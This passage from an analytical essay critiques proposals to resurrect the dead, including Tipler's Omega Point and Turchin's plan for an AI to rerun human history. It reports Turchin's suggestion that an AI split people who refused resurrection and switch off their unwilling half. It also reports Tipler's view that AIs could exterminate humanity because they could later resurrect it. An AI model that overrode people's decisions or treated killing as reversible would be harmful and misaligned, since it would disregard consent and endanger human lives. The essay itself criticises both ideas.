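Tipler would prefer a physical connection to the dead. The light that bounced off Julius Caesar is still travelling, and in a collapsing universe all of it would eventually reach the beings near the Omega Point. In a note to the 1989 paper, he concedes that he has ignored the scattering of light and can't say how much information anyone could recover. In another, he says that in an infinite universe the information would disperse and never come together again. Descendants in a universe that keeps expanding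 could not catch up with the light, since nothing travels faster. And anyone who did collect light reflected from Caesar's face would learn very little about his brain.

Leslie adds that quantum theory may make the past impossible to reconstruct exactly. Tipler himself holds that the present has many possible pasts, and that Caesar appears in the overwhelming majority of them, though not all.

Without infinite computing power, descendants can't make up for missing information about a dead person by simulating every possible version of them. Seth Lloyd has estimated that the visible universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Just 400 unknown yes-or-no facts about a person leave 2⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, which is more than that limit, and a human memory contains vastly more than 400 facts. Even if descendants could run every candidate, they couldn't tell which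 one had lived.

### Rerunning history

Alexey Turchin proposes a way to bring back the dead that doesn't require a collapsing universe. Turchin and colleagues mention it briefly in their survey of simulations, and Turchin works it out in *You Only Live Twice*. A future AI would collect everything that survives about the past, including archives, videos, and DNA from graves, old furniture or even soil. It would then simulate all of human history, steering events to match the records. Homer, for instance, would have to write the *Iliad*. When somebody died, the AI would save a copy of their mind and move it to an afterlife, which would at first resemble the one their religion had promised.

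Simulating everyone together has an advantage over rebuilding people one at a time, because one piece of evidence can help reconstruct many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it. Turchin thinks the project would need the resources of no more than one solar system.

The AI would fill gaps in the records at random. Turchin imagines a man called Bob who wants his dead friend John back but can't remember whether John's surname was Smith or Simpson. Bob lets a quantum event decide and gets Simpson, although the real man was Smith. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so in another branch he gets Smith. If there are also universes where Bob's friend was Simpson, the Bobs there will produce some Smiths too, so every Bob's friend comes back somewhere, though often to a Bob who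 knew the other man.

The scheme works as intended only if many-worlds or something like it is true, and if people in other universes, whom we will never meet, make the same effort. Turchin admits that without a multiverse, Bob gets only an imperfect copy. Even with a multiverse, a widow might welcome home a stranger who sincerely misremembers their marriage. Turchin expects good results for people who died recently, but uncertainty grows exponentially as the AI goes further back, and before some date the records would be too thin for the scheme to work.

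He also sees that reliving history means suffering it again. The AI could switch off experience when pain became unbearable, but he would set that threshold so high that most people never reach it. The AI would skip the experience of dying in a fire but not an ordinary night of toothache. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, so a faithful rerun would put billions of children through their last illness a second time. If the AI had to discard attempts that didn't match the records, it would also create people who suffered and were not the ones it was trying to bring back.

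Skipping more pain would make the copies less accurate. Turchin suggests leaving out the toothache and choosing at random whether the patient then pays for an implant. This spares the patient a bad night but may produce a slightly different person. He notes that if the AI could predict how suffering changes people without simulating it, it wouldn't need the simulation. Tipler avoids the problem because his Omega Point could begin with a person's memories as they were at death and repeat none of the past, but that requires the information Turchin is trying to recover.

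Turchin's proposal for people who don't want to come back is more worrying. He suggests that the AI split some of them into two personalities, one that wants to live and one that doesn't, and turn off the second. A person who had carefully decided against resurrection would be unlikely to feel that the AI had respected that decision.

### Without the Omega Point

Prisco keeps Tipler's hope of resurrection but drops his physics, a position he calls "Soft Tiplerianism". He claims only that our descendants might be able and willing to restore the dead, and finds that possibility enough to replace religion. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Missing information is a much bigger problem than computing power, which may not be an obstacle if Bostrom's estimates are roughly right. Someone whose brain is well preserved, or who leaves decades of video and letters, has a better chance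 of being restored than a medieval peasant. But a model that fits every letter might satisfy the family and still have little in common with the writer's inner life.

Turchin's use of Fedorov offers a more persuasive motive than Tipler's game theory because it starts from attachments people already have. We care for the terminally ill although raising healthy new children would take fewer resources. If descendants restored one woman they loved, she would want her parents back, and they would want theirs, until everyone had returned. Somebody would have to begin this chain, and the restored people would need enough influence to have their own wishes granted. Most of the dead also have no living person who misses them, so the chain might reach them very late or break first.

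Belief in resurrection can make killing look less serious. Tipler told Horgan that advanced AIs could exterminate humanity but that he wasn't worried, because they would know they could resurrect us. He said they would think of killing us as putting us "on ice", and would be morally obliged to bring us back. If they acted on that belief and Tipler's physics was wrong, everyone they killed would stay dead.
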